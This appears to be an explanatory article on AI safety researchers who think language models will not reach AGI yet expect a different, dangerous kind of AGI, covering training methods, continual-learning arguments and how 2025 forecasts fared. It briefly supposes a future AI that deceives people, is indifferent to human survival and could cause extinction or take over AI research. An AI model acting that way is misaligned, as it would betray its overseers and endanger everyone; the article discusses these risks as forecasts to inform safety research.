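# AI safety researchers who think language models are a dead end but still expect dangerous AGI

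## What do these researchers believe, and who are they?

Large language models (LLMs) are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most people who work on preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI expect the danger to come from LLMs or systems developed from them. A small number of researchers think LLMs, however useful they become, will not turn into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could plan and complete, without human help, any intellectual project a capable person could. They still expect people to build AGI sooner or later, using a different kind of AI. They expect that AI to cause a catastrophe, quite possibly human extinction, unless people do far more safety research before it arrives.

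Steven Byrnes (2025) gave the fullest account of this position in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects someone to discover a learning method that works much as the human brain does and needs far less computing power than an LLM. He thinks such an AI would deceive people and not care whether they live or die, unless researchers first make a conceptual breakthrough. Thane Ruthenis (2025) wrote in *A Bear Case* that once somebody finds a non-LLM approach to AGI, everyone will by default be dead in less than a year.

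### How developers make a language model

Developers first pretrain an LLM, using an enormous quantity of text to train it to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Researchers call this imitation learning. In Liron Shapira's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Byrnes put the quantity at tens of thousands of human lifetimes' worth of data. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A model that predicts well what a knowledgeable person would write next can also answer questions, because the most likely continuation of a question is often a sensible answer. For several years developers improved their models mainly by doing more pretraining. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased its pretraining about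 a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and much of its progress came from that increase.

After pretraining, developers train the model further, much of it through reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system to act in ways that earn more reward. Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), described two versions of RL in his and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). In one, people compare the model's outputs, developers train a second module to tell better outputs from worse ones, and that module supplies the reward. In the other, the model writes out long chains of reasoning while attempting tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as problems in mathematics or code. Developers keep the reasoning that led to correct answers and train the model to reason like that in general.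 This second version is RL from verifiable rewards, which came to prominence in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1.

In 2016, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, compared AI training to a cake, and the RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* applies his comparison to LLMs. Pretraining is the bulk of the cake, the tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions is the icing, and reinforcement learning (RL) is the cherry on top. For agents (LLMs that carry out tasks with software tools), RL may now take much more computing power than the comparison suggests.

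Demski thinks each new stage of training raises the ceiling on what a model can do. Pretraining alone can take a model no further than what humans can write in bulk, human feedback can take it as far as humans can recognise a good answer, and checkable tasks can take it further still. Byrnes agrees that reinforcement learning (RL) makes the models better at things companies care about, but in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) he argued that imitation still supplies most of what an LLM can do. He uses "LLM" broadly, to include models that handle images as well as text, models with any amount of further training, and the surrounding software, or "scaffolding", that lets a model use tools. His claim that LLMs will not reach AGI therefore also covers today's coding agents and their successors.

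### What the other terms mean

People use "AGI" to mean different things. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra quoted OpenAI's definition in her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". She said the best model at the time did not meet it and could not, for example, run a vending machine at a profit. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* in Daily Nous, four academics argued in a *Nature* commentary that generally intelligent machines already exist by reasonable standards. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, calls AGI a flawed concept for describing the future of AI, even in its most coherent form.

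By the standard of the *Nature* commentary, the claim that LLMs will never become AGI is already false. Byrnes uses a much harder test. His example in *Foom & Doom 1* is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, without human intervention. A group of AIs would also count, since no single person builds a large company alone. He says that if people were like current AI systems, they could do narrow parts of such a project but would need angels to keep intervening to assign tasks and keep it on track. He cares about whether a system can figure out what it doesn't know, not how much it already knows, so a high exam score does little to change his mind. This makes his claim clear, but it can't be decisively tested until very late in AI development.

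Superintelligence means AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in nearly every field. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI (or sometimes superintelligence) will arrive. A careful timeline is a probability distribution over possible dates rather than a single year.

A paradigm here means a family of learning algorithms and training methods, and a new paradigm would get its abilities from a different source than LLMs do. In the Shapira interview, Byrnes distinguished what an AI can do from where it gets the ability. Because he thinks LLMs get theirs mainly from predicting human text, he counts everything from the first GPT to the latest agents as a single paradigm. Demski sees the same history as a series of pivots, and takes them as a sign that companies will change their methods again when the current ones stop producing progress. The two could therefore disagree about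 whether a new training technique was a new paradigm. Ruthenis allows that the missing approach might be only a slight tweak to the LLM architecture, in which case the dangerous system could look very much like another LLM from the outside.

### Three separate questions

Whether LLMs will become AGI, when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be are separate questions, though people often treat them as one in public debate. Byrnes complains that many people seem to believe either that LLMs will reach AGI within a couple of years or that the whole idea is hype. If those were the only options, anyone who doubted LLMs would also have to doubt the danger. The table shows three camps that answer the questions differently.

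| Who | Will LLMs become AGI? | When does AGI arrive? | How dangerous is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers who expect LLMs to scale | Yes or probably, with further improvements | Often within a few years | Seriously dangerous, though estimates vary widely |
| Sceptics about both LLMs and the danger, such as LeCun | No | Not soon, and LeCun rejects the term itself | Manageable |
| Byrnes, Ruthenis, Benson-Tilsen, Wyeth and Wentworth | No, or not on present evidence | Somewhere from a few years to a few decades | Catastrophic unless much more safety work comes first |

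Demski belongs in the top row. Benson-Tilsen, his opponent in the 2025 debate, understood him to largely agree with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems descended from LLMs take over AI research and improve themselves to superintelligence within a few years. People in this row disagree considerably about how great the danger is. Byrnes finds it baffling that so many of them put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or lower, but others who expect LLMs to scale are about as pessimistic as he is. The table leaves out the many people in industry and economics who expect LLMs to keep improving and don't consider that dangerous.

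LeCun is the best-known person in the middle row. He has said for years that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence, and he has dismissed the fear of extinction. He and Byrnes largely agree about LLMs but disagree about what to do next. LeCun wants to build the successor, while Byrnes regards attempts to find a more powerful replacement for LLMs as the most dangerous work in AI. Byrnes worries that campaigns against LLMs help the researchers seeking a replacement, who can say that they dislike LLMs too and present their own work as safer. He thinks most of these researchers are sincere but mistaken.

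### The researchers

Byrnes trained as a physicist, with a doctorate from Berkeley and a postdoc at Harvard. He worked at Draper, a nonprofit applied research laboratory, from 2015 to 2021. He began studying AGI safety in his free time in 2019, as he recounts in *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*. According to his LessWrong profile, he is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit. He studies what he calls brain-like AGI, meaning AGI that learns and makes decisions using the same basic methods as the human brain, whether people copy those methods from neuroscience or reinvent them.

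Byrnes is the firmest of the five about LLMs. In 2025 he wrote that they would not scale to superintelligence "not soon, not ever", whatever developers added to them, though he granted that he could be wrong. Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, summed up his position that year as a prediction that LLMs would plateau. Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau" early in 2026 because chess engines also keep getting better at chess. He now says that LLMs will never match the brain in some respects, however much they improve in others. In a reply to a reader of his July 2026 essay, he described the missing ability as a kind of figuring things out, especially over long stretches of time. He was confident in the same reply that LLMs could not wipe out humanity and then go on to colonise the galaxy. He still leaned towards thinking they could not wipe out humanity at all, even if they didn't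 have to survive on their own afterwards, but he was less confident about that. When pressed for the probability of catastrophe from AI of any kind, he gave Shapira 90%, with caveats about what such a number means and a plea that everyone keep working to make things go better.

In *A Bear Case*, published in March 2025, the independent alignment researcher Ruthenis predicted that none of the known ways of improving LLMs would lead to AGI, and that the models would become very useful tools in the economy. But he called this a baseline that he was "not fully committed" to, and wrote that if AI solved mathematics he would not know how to estimate the consequences, which might invalidate the rest of his predictions. In a footnote he admitted to nagging doubts that he might be retreating from the evidence step by step. One reader objected that the things Ruthenis said would change his mind amounted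 to AGI having already arrived, an objection that bears on his whole group.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen formerly worked on alignment theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. As of July 2025, his claim is more modest than Byrnes's, since he does not rule out that a descendant of LLMs could reach AGI. He argues that the performance of current systems is not very strong evidence that they have the makings of a strong mind, and that building one takes a great many algorithmic ideas, few of which humans have. He doubts that LLMs form concepts for themselves, as a child does with "chair" before learning the word, instead of copying them. Benson-Tilsen concludes that AGI within ten years is not extremely likely, which leaves room for it to be fairly likely. He thinks people trying to reduce the risk put too much into plans that help only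 if AGI comes within a decade.

Cole Wyeth's background is in the mathematics of ideal agents, particularly AIXI, a theoretical model of a perfect learner with unlimited computing power. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis adapts a picture he credits to Wyeth, in which an LLM's abilities are scattered points, each with a small neighbourhood around it, rather than a connected region. On this view, a model can do one task superbly and fail at another that any human would find just as easy.

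John Wentworth is an independent alignment researcher who also doubts that LLMs lead to AGI. He works on natural abstractions, the hypothesis that very different minds, human and artificial, will settle on many of the same concepts, whereas Byrnes starts from neuroscience.

Some researchers who expect an AI catastrophe have not taken a side on whether LLMs are a dead end. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Byrnes summarised their case in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, writing that people are trying to build superintelligence and will succeed sooner or later, though they have not yet. This argument does not depend on which kind of AI gets there. Byrnes agreed with about 90% of the book but leaned more towards superintelligence arriving late than Yudkowsky and Soares did.

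Demski wrote in 2025 that for several years his estimate of when superintelligence would arrive had depended heavily on whom he had talked to last. His median date would be decades away after a conversation with Benson-Tilsen, but less than ten years away after one with *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. The release of o1 and then *AI 2027* inclined him toward the shorter estimate. By then, Benson-Tilsen understood him to give about a 50% chance that AI capable of rapidly improving itself without limit would arrive by 2029.

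### How many people hold this view

Nobody in this literature offers a count of these researchers. The figure that circulates is Byrnes's impression rather than a survey result. He wrote in June 2025 that probably more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth, continuous path to superintelligence. He listed organisations where he thinks pretty much everyone assumes this, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the government AI safety institutes. He also scrolled through twenty posts on the Alignment Forum, the main discussion site for technical alignment research, before finding one that neither dealt with aligning today's LLMs nor took their continuous scaling for granted.

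This is thin evidence about what researchers believe. Byrnes himself remarks that many of the people he is counting would agree, if asked directly, that AI methods might change in important ways before superintelligence, but would then answer every other question as though no change were coming. So his 95% describes a working assumption more than a considered opinion, and a survey that asked directly about paradigm change might well find many more doubters. The forum posts have the same weakness, because a researcher who gave LLMs only a 30% chance of reaching AGI would still have good reason to write about the most capable systems available for experiments today.

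## Why do they think language models cannot become general intelligence?

Byrnes argues that LLMs get most of their ability by imitating what people wrote, and that imitating people can't give any practical system their ability to keep learning. If he is right about both, an LLM can use the concepts people have already built, and combine them very well, but it can't keep building new ones as a community of scientists does. He defended the first claim in July 2026 and the second in a March 2026 essay. He deliberately kept the March essay narrow, and asked readers not to conclude from it alone that LLMs are stupid or that they can't scale to superintelligence. To conclude that LLMs can never become general intelligence, he also needs to show that adding a learning loop wouldn't give them the ability to keep learning, a claim he has argued for much less.

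### How much reinforcement learning contributes

In pretraining, a model gets a correction for every token it predicts. In RL from verifiable rewards, it may write thousands of tokens and then get a single pass or fail signal, so it gets far less information per hour of compute than in pretraining. Byrnes estimates that even if RL took half of all training compute, it might supply only about 0.01% of the information. He doesn't know RL's actual share of compute, but he cites one guess of 20% and allows that it could be more than half.

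A reader asked why companies would use a fifth of their computing on such a poor source. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to get the same improvement at the frontier with less computing. Another reader pointed to diminishing returns. The error that pretraining can still remove is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the −0.05, so ten times the computing removes only about 11% of it. Both answers are reasonable, but they also show that information is a poor measure of usefulness, because much of what a model learns in pretraining is trivia that no customer will ask about.

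Byrnes also counts "bits of selection", the number of times one would have to halve a space of possibilities to reach a given success rate. Suppose a model that emitted random tokens would complete some task once in 10^100 attempts, that imitation raises this to once in a thousand, and that RL raises it to 90%. Imitation then accounts for log₂(10^97), or about 322 bits, and RL for log₂(900), or about 10. The numbers are invented, and the measure heavily favours whichever kind of training comes first, because learning to write English rules out almost every random string. Byrnes accepts that the last 10 bits can separate a useless system from a valuable one, but he still considers imitation's contribution far larger.

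He cites several experiments in support. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that a model without RL could generally solve the problems its RL-trained counterpart solved, if given up to about a thousand tries. An interpretability paper co-written by Neel Nanda of DeepMind concluded that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning moves it already has, such as backtracking or re-examining an assumption. Byrnes warns against relying on these results, because the researchers used open models that are now old.

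*ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) reported the opposite: RL-trained models solved problems that the original models failed on every attempt. Byrnes doubts that this shows a new ability. If a solution takes 20 correct steps in a row and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed about once in 10^20 attempts, too rarely to observe in an experiment. If RL raises each step to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time without having learned any new kind of step. This is a fair objection to the paper, but it also supports the case for LLMs. Making familiar steps reliable can turn a practically impossible task into a routine one, so RL could greatly extend what LLMs can do without teaching them new concepts.

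Byrnes finds further evidence in the reasoning that models write out before they answer. The reward usually depends only on the answer, so RL puts no pressure on the reasoning to stay readable. If RL had thoroughly remade the models, he would expect their reasoning to drift towards apparently random tokens, but it is still mostly intelligible English. Readers objected that a model's internal computation could change a great deal while its written reasoning stayed legible, and that English might simply be an efficient medium for reasoning. Byrnes agreed that RL could add some new internal concepts without spoiling the English. But he argued that a mature mathematician's notes would baffle her teenage self, and that RL has not changed any LLM's reasoning that much.

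Byrnes doesn't think RL is weak in general. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, started from random play and surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours. Some readers see current LLMs as RL models that happened to start from a text predictor, and expect them to surpass the best humans in mathematics and coding too. Byrnes replies that LLMs do best where they have both human examples and automatic checks, as in debugging software. He has seen no demonstration that checks alone can take an LLM to mastery of a subject far from anything people have thought about, though he calls the question open. His estimate of RL's share therefore describes current training methods, which companies could change. He relies on his argument about learning to support a lasting limit.

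### Why imitating a learner is not the same as learning

Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean a process of acquiring new ways of understanding the world, building each on the last without any obvious ceiling, and discovering things that nobody has demonstrated. AlphaZero did this over millions of games, and a person does it over twenty years in a career. Many people use the term for something less demanding, that a model keeps track of information from one session to the next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that a longer context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, might be enough for that. But Byrnes says that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old skip those twenty years of a career, and that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

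He then asks whether a model could acquire this capacity by watching a learner. His example is a deep Q-network, an RL system that DeepMind built in 2013 to play Atari games. In his thought experiment, researchers record one as it learns Breakout over a million steps, adjusting its weights as it goes. They train a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, to predict each next move in the record, and then freeze the transformer's weights. Byrnes thinks the transformer would not keep improving over the next ten million moves and end up playing better than anything in the record.

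Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every possible computer program, could imitate the Q-network perfectly because it would eventually find the network's learning rule and keep running it. A transformer, by contrast, can only settle on the closest match among the functions it can compute. It would have to use temporary activations and fixed weights to reproduce what happens when a different network changes its weights millions of times. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the result of a long learning process is to run that process, and a system that does so is no longer imitating. He thinks an LLM can imitate a person, Joe, as he is today or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, but can't imitate the month of change in a way that would carry over to Joe spending years creating a new field.

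Byrnes accepts that a transformer can learn briefly within its context by mimicking a few steps of weight adjustment, citing von Oswald and colleagues (2022). He grants that future LLMs might match a country of human geniuses over one minute, because people can't learn much in a minute either. Another reader noted that a transformer with D layers can carry out only on the order of D successive steps of gradient descent (the usual procedure for adjusting weights) in one pass, however long its context. The reader therefore blamed the transformer rather than imitation, since a network with a large internal state that persisted from one step to the next might escape this limit. Byrnes agreed that a state of, say, a billion numbers could in principle stand in for another network's weights. He believes that training would never find such a solution in practice and that running it would waste enormous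 amounts of computing, but he declined to give his reasons in detail.

Researchers have tried to build imitators of this kind by training transformers on the recorded histories of RL agents. Byrnes dismisses the whole field after reading three of its papers. He complains that the researchers confuse learning a teacher's strategies with learning how the teacher learns. For example, someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat a video-game opponent may then do it in five minutes, but only because the friend had already found its weak point. As a test, Byrnes suggests cutting off the record well before the teacher reaches its best and seeing whether the student does better than anything it saw. The reader who had recommended one of the papers conceded that its graph didn't show the student doing this, but still thought some of the work had achieved real transfer to very different tasks.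 Three papers are a small sample for dismissing a whole field, but his test is a good one.

Another reader doubted this kind of argument, writing that ten years earlier it would have shown that no transformer could do eight hours of expert programming, since a programmer has to learn an unfamiliar code base while working. Byrnes answered that a person who had read two billion lines of code, a century of reading day and night, could do those tasks without learning anything new. He may well be right, but his answer makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can explain almost any success as a recombination of things in the training data. A fair test would need a subject entirely absent from the training data.

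### The linear algebra experiment

Byrnes describes such a test. Developers would train an LLM from scratch on data that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They would then put one or more linear algebra textbooks into its context window and ask difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail to answer them or to develop the subject further. When he made the prediction, he wrote that nobody had run the experiment.

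The concepts of linear algebra (matrices, rank, determinants, eigenvectors and many more) are explained in terms of one another. A typical textbook sentence links one of them to another, so it is gibberish to a reader who knows none of them. A student gets past this by spending weeks or months with the book. Her brain changes as she works, and a sentence that meant nothing in the first week makes sense in the fourth. If she could send her finished notes back in time to herself at the start, they wouldn't help her much, because they would be another textbook and she would still have to learn the subject.

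An LLM's weights do not change while it works. It produces text one token at a time, and for each token it runs the context through a fixed stack of layers, an operation called a forward pass. Each layer works on the output of the layers below it. One layer can process many parts of a text at once, but where one idea depends on another, the model has to work them out in successive layers. Byrnes thinks it can't make progress on eigenvectors in any layer until earlier layers have made sense of matrices and matrix multiplication. If the weights contain none of these concepts, the model has to work through all of them in order within one pass, and then again for the next token. A high layer's results can reach the low layers on the next pass only through the chosen token, which carries at most 17 bits in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

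Byrnes's main critic in the comments replied that writing removes the depth limit. A model can use one pass to work out part of a problem, write that part down and continue from there, so over thousands of tokens it performs far more successive steps than it has layers. Developers train models to reason in writing for this reason. The critic suggested that a model could work out what a matrix does and then write an explanation that its early layers could absorb quickly. The stored activations for that passage would serve in place of updated weights. RL could train a model to do this well by rewarding it for writing several explanations of the same idea, inventing analogies that suit its processing, noticing when an explanation has failed and looking for a better one. The critic said the process might be messy and extremely inefficient, but that the human discovery of linear algebra was too.

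Byrnes answered that a model's notes are just more text in the context window. The textbooks presumably already explain that one can think of a matrix as a linear transformation, so adding the model's own version gives it a longer textbook, which it must still make sense of in one pass. He believes that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to an LLM trained without any linear algebra, not even the original notebooks of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped invent the subject.

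Byrnes and his critic both think that current models would fail the test, and both accept that a model with a scratchpad can, in a trivial sense, carry out any computation by following instructions it doesn't understand. They disagree about whether a new concept can be flattened, meaning restated in terms the model already has, so that a few layers are enough to unpack it. For example, someone could describe an eigenvector without mentioning matrices, as a list of numbers that a certain recipe of multiplications and additions only stretches or shrinks. It is much less clear whether a model could do research with a large stock of such descriptions. Byrnes hasn't proved that it couldn't, and his claim covers every possible text, which is a lot to claim on intuition. His critic, who had no example of a model doing it, ended the exchange rating the idea a little less likely than before.

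Another reader agreed with Byrnes, arguing that human learning involves an enormous number of changes that build on each other, and that a method that compressed them into perhaps ten steps would fail in practice. The same reader wondered what would happen if the first layer could use the final layer's output from the previous token. If that small design change were enough, written reasoning might be enough too.

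The critic also replies that, even if Byrnes is right, AI research may not need anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, because statistics, computer science and machine learning already have well-developed concepts and plenty of easy improvements remain. LLMs could then automate the research without being able to found a new field, and might help to invent AGI even if they could never become it. This is the most damaging reply, because it could be true even if every step of Byrnes's argument were sound. When Shapira asked Byrnes in their 2026 interview whether an AI would need the missing ability to take over the world, Byrnes said that he didn't really know.

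As everyday evidence for his view of the context window, he points out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data. He also says that people doing very original work report that LLMs get confused and fall back on familiar ideas, and that the models struggle most with large private code bases full of idiosyncratic, interlocking parts. None of this is decisive. Companies would want knowledge in the weights even if models could learn perfectly well from context, since training on a textbook once is cheaper than supplying it with every question.

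Some researchers think the context window is a good place for a model to learn. *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, separates the new knowledge that the context provides from the reasoning the model already has and needs to use it. It presents learning from context as an attractive alternative to changing the weights, which is expensive and can damage existing skills. Byrnes would say that knowledge and reasoning can't be separated this way in a subject like linear algebra, where a person can't reason with the knowledge until they have absorbed a good deal of it.

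### The sealed box

Byrnes illustrates the missing ability with a larger thought experiment. Between 30,000 BC and today, people invented mathematics, science and a global economy worth about $100 trillion without any new training data from outside. He doesn't think millions of LLMs sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new data from people, would build up knowledge in the same open-ended way. In the March essay he gave a shorter version in response to Amodei, who predicts "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes says a real country of geniuses, sealed up for a century, would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy, but LLMs with very long context windows would not.

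One commenter objected that people in a box need data too. Babies raised with no one to talk to would never learn to speak, and early humans had their senses and the physical world to learn from. The virtual world in Byrnes's example answers part of this. Another reader made a better objection, that a human lifetime is short and humanity advanced because each generation taught the next. LLMs could do the same if a million copies of one model each gathered a week of experience and developers added the results to the next model's training data. Byrnes replied that this amounts to a model fine-tuning itself (continuing to train on new data), which would be continual learning if it worked, but he doesn't expect it to work.

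### Training a model on its own output

The mathematics here is simple in the ideal case. Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives to a text x. Its developers collect a very large number of samples and train a new version, q, on them. Training minimises the average surprise:

−Σ p(x) log q(x)

This quantity equals the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q. The entropy does not depend on q, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The model already predicts its own output as well as possible, so the average gradient is zero and the training changes nothing.

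That holds when the developers sample at a temperature of 1, drawing each token with the probability the model gives it. A temperature T replaces each next-token probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T). If developers sample at T, train the model until it matches the results, and repeat this n times, the exponent becomes (1/T)^n. For example, if T = ½ and the model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, the split is about 69 to 31 after one round, 84 to 16 after two, and 96 to 4 after three. Any temperature below 1 drives the model towards always choosing its most likely token, and any temperature above 1 drives it towards choosing every token with equal probability. In both cases the model learns nothing about the world. Real training also uses limited samples and imperfect optimisation, which add further errors.

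The result no longer applies once something filters the output. Suppose the developers keep only the texts that pass a check, and a fraction Z of all texts pass. The training target is now p(x)/Z for texts that passed and zero for the rest, which differs from p by log₂(1/Z) bits. If one text in a thousand passes, the check supplies about 10 bits for every text the developers keep, which is close to what Byrnes credited to RL in his made-up example. Computers can test programs and verify formal proofs, so this derivation doesn't rule out a model improving at programming or mathematics by practising on its own attempts. As the model improves, it can find answers it would never have found at the start.

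Byrnes accepts that checks help, but he points out that people did mathematics for thousands of years before proof-checking software existed. To match them, a sealed box of LLMs would have to judge for itself which ideas were true and which were worth developing. He also considers a model that thinks for a long time, writes up its conclusion and trains only on the write-up. The derivation doesn't rule this out either, because a conclusion reached after long thought can differ from the model's immediate answer. He expects this to work a little at first, but then he expects some mistakes to get into the weights and the model to build on them, making more mistakes and getting worse over time. Another reader replied that this danger comes from training on unchecked output, and that AI systems that ran experiments and consulted people would catch many of their errors. Byrnes has no measurements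 to support his forecast of decline, and he says time will tell.

### Other ways of putting knowledge into the weights

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) described a way to put a document's contents into a model's weights in under a second. LoRA is a standard technique that adapts a model by adding a small set of weights, called an adapter, without changing the original ones. The researchers trained a second network to read a document and produce an adapter in a single pass, so that the adapted model would respond without the document as the original model does with the document in its context. In tests on a model with about two billion parameters, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score that the original model got with the passage in its context on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The usual way of distilling a passage into the weights took more than 100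 seconds and did worse. With the new method, the model could also recall a number hidden in a document of 40,000 tokens, though the original model could handle only 8,000.

A reader offered this to Byrnes as a sign that continual learning was arriving. Byrnes called the ideas cool but said they weren't what he meant, and the training objective supports his view. The adapter is trained to match the model's responses when the document is in its context. If the model can't understand linear algebra from a textbook in its context window, the adapter will be trained to reproduce its mistakes. Charakorn and colleagues tested recall and question answering, not whether a model could build on an unfamiliar subject. Another reader asked whether much larger adapters, updated repeatedly, might be enough to develop new fields. That would be a different system, and the experiments don't show whether it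 would work.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the same eight-billion-parameter model. One experiment trained the model on three unrelated tasks in turn: using software tools, answering questions about finance, and biology. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, gained almost 40% on finance but lost nearly all of it after the biology stage. Methods that compress the context barely helped with new tasks. The steadiest method trained each new version of the model partly to imitate the previous one, and only it finished all three tasks at or above the model's starting scores. But methods of that type were slow to replace outdated facts. A form of RL did best at that, as long as its reward signal was reliable. These results favour Byrnes's view that lasting learning has to happen in the weights. They also show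 that several ways of training the weights to do this already work to some extent, though on subjects whose basic concepts pretraining had presumably covered.

A small model may also make continual learning look harder than it is. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an overview by a researcher in the field, larger pretrained models forget much less when they learn something new, so new training wiping out old skills is less of a worry than it was. The weakest point now is cumulative learning, where each thing a system learns makes the next one easier, as it does for a mathematician who has already mastered hundreds of concepts. That is close to the ability Byrnes says is missing, but the overview does not treat the gap as permanent. Combining notes, retrieval and distillation into the weights might be enough, and cost may be the main reason developers don't do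 this more. Or researchers may have to remove the sharp boundary between learning in context and learning in training, a boundary the brain doesn't have.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* comes nearer to the linear algebra experiment. In this 2026 paper, researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on data from which they had removed nearly all documents about Rust, a programming language, leaving about 3%. When they restored the full data, the model caught up with a normally trained model after seeing only a few per cent of the Rust tokens that model had needed to reach the same level. So a model with broad training can learn a missing subject quickly. But it learned through further training, which changes the weights, and the researchers did not test whether it could learn Rust from a manual in its context window. Rust also shares most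 of its ideas with other programming languages that stayed in the data. Linear algebra would be much harder to recover if everything that builds on it were missing as well.

### Benson-Tilsen and Wyeth

Benson-Tilsen argues that a correct answer to a hard question is much weaker evidence of general abilities in an LLM than in a person. A person has usually had to develop such abilities to answer it, whereas an LLM has absorbed an enormous amount of text. This argument doesn't depend on the number of layers in a transformer, so his doubts would remain even if Byrnes were wrong about the layers. Byrnes thinks LLMs have a decent understanding of nearly everything people have written down but cannot extend it. Benson-Tilsen credits them with less understanding because he suspects that their concepts are copied.

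Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen also differ on how much is missing. Byrnes expects one discovery, a learning method like the brain's, to supply most of it, while Benson-Tilsen thinks many ideas are missing. A working method of continual learning would therefore remove Byrnes's main objection to LLMs but only one of Benson-Tilsen's. Benson-Tilsen still draws the milder conclusion, because he argues that the evidence is weak, which doesn't show that LLMs will fail. Demski's point about the rising ceiling is a reason to expect further progress, but it doesn't show that few ideas are still missing.

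Wyeth's picture of scattered abilities describes what LLMs can do but doesn't explain the cause. If it is accurate, training on more tasks adds more points but leaves gaps between them. That could be true even if RL contributed far more than Byrnes believes, since RL also trains on particular tasks. The picture is weaker as an argument against AGI, because AI companies can keep paying for more points, and with enough of them the gaps might become too small to matter for most work. The gaps would matter permanently only if some important tasks were so far from anything people have done that nobody could write training examples for them. Founding a new science is the obvious candidate.

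## How has that doubt fared against the models of 2025 and 2026?

Of the five researchers, Ruthenis has made the most testable predictions. In *A Bear Case*, published in March 2025, he said what he expected from particular models and benchmarks, which Byrnes has mostly avoided doing. Several readers gave his overall picture a 60% to 80% chance of being right. Ruthenis expected rival pictures of AI progress to lose nearly all their plausibility by the end of 2025.

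### The forecasts of March 2025

| Forecast | How it stands in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Each new GPT model will improve on the last by less | Failed for the products, untested for pretraining alone |
| Agents will stay unreliable on long, complex tasks | Failed for programming |
| LLMs will probably beat the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025 | Came true months late |
| Claims of tenfold gains in programmers' productivity are overstated | Borne out so far |
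| Reports of AI innovating on its own will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Failed in mathematics, if OpenAI's account is accurate |
| RL will not generalise much beyond tasks that are easy to check | Disputed |
| Rival pictures of AI progress will lose their plausibility by the end of 2025 | Failed |
| LLMs will still be only tools in the 2030s, with no AGI | Not yet testable |

Ruthenis wrote that LLMs were as bad at staying on course through a long task as GPT-3.5 had been. He said software agents broke down once a code base became complex enough, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident. He thought newer models had memorised more templates, which let them fool people for longer. Many programmers soon had a different experience. According to *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes via Simon Willison* (2026), the developer Simon Willison told PyCon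 US that coding agents became good enough for real work in November 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of that year on reinforcement learning.

Willison (2026) later published a chart of weekly changes to Datasette, his open-source project. In its busiest week, in 2026, the project gained 37,022 lines of code, more than twice as many as in the next busiest period, in 2018. He linked the spike to four recent models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The chart covers one developer and counts lines, so it is weak evidence of how useful the code was. But an agent that regularly collapsed in a complicated code base would have been little help on a project that old.

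METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a broader measure called the "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model succeeds at in half its attempts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours.

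Ruthenis distrusted this measure from the start because METR's tasks are set up more tidily than real work, which gives models fewer chances to make mistakes. METR acknowledges the difference. His objection is a reason to expect less of a model with a 12-hour score in an office, but it does little to explain why the scores rose so fast, since the tasks were already tidy in early 2025.

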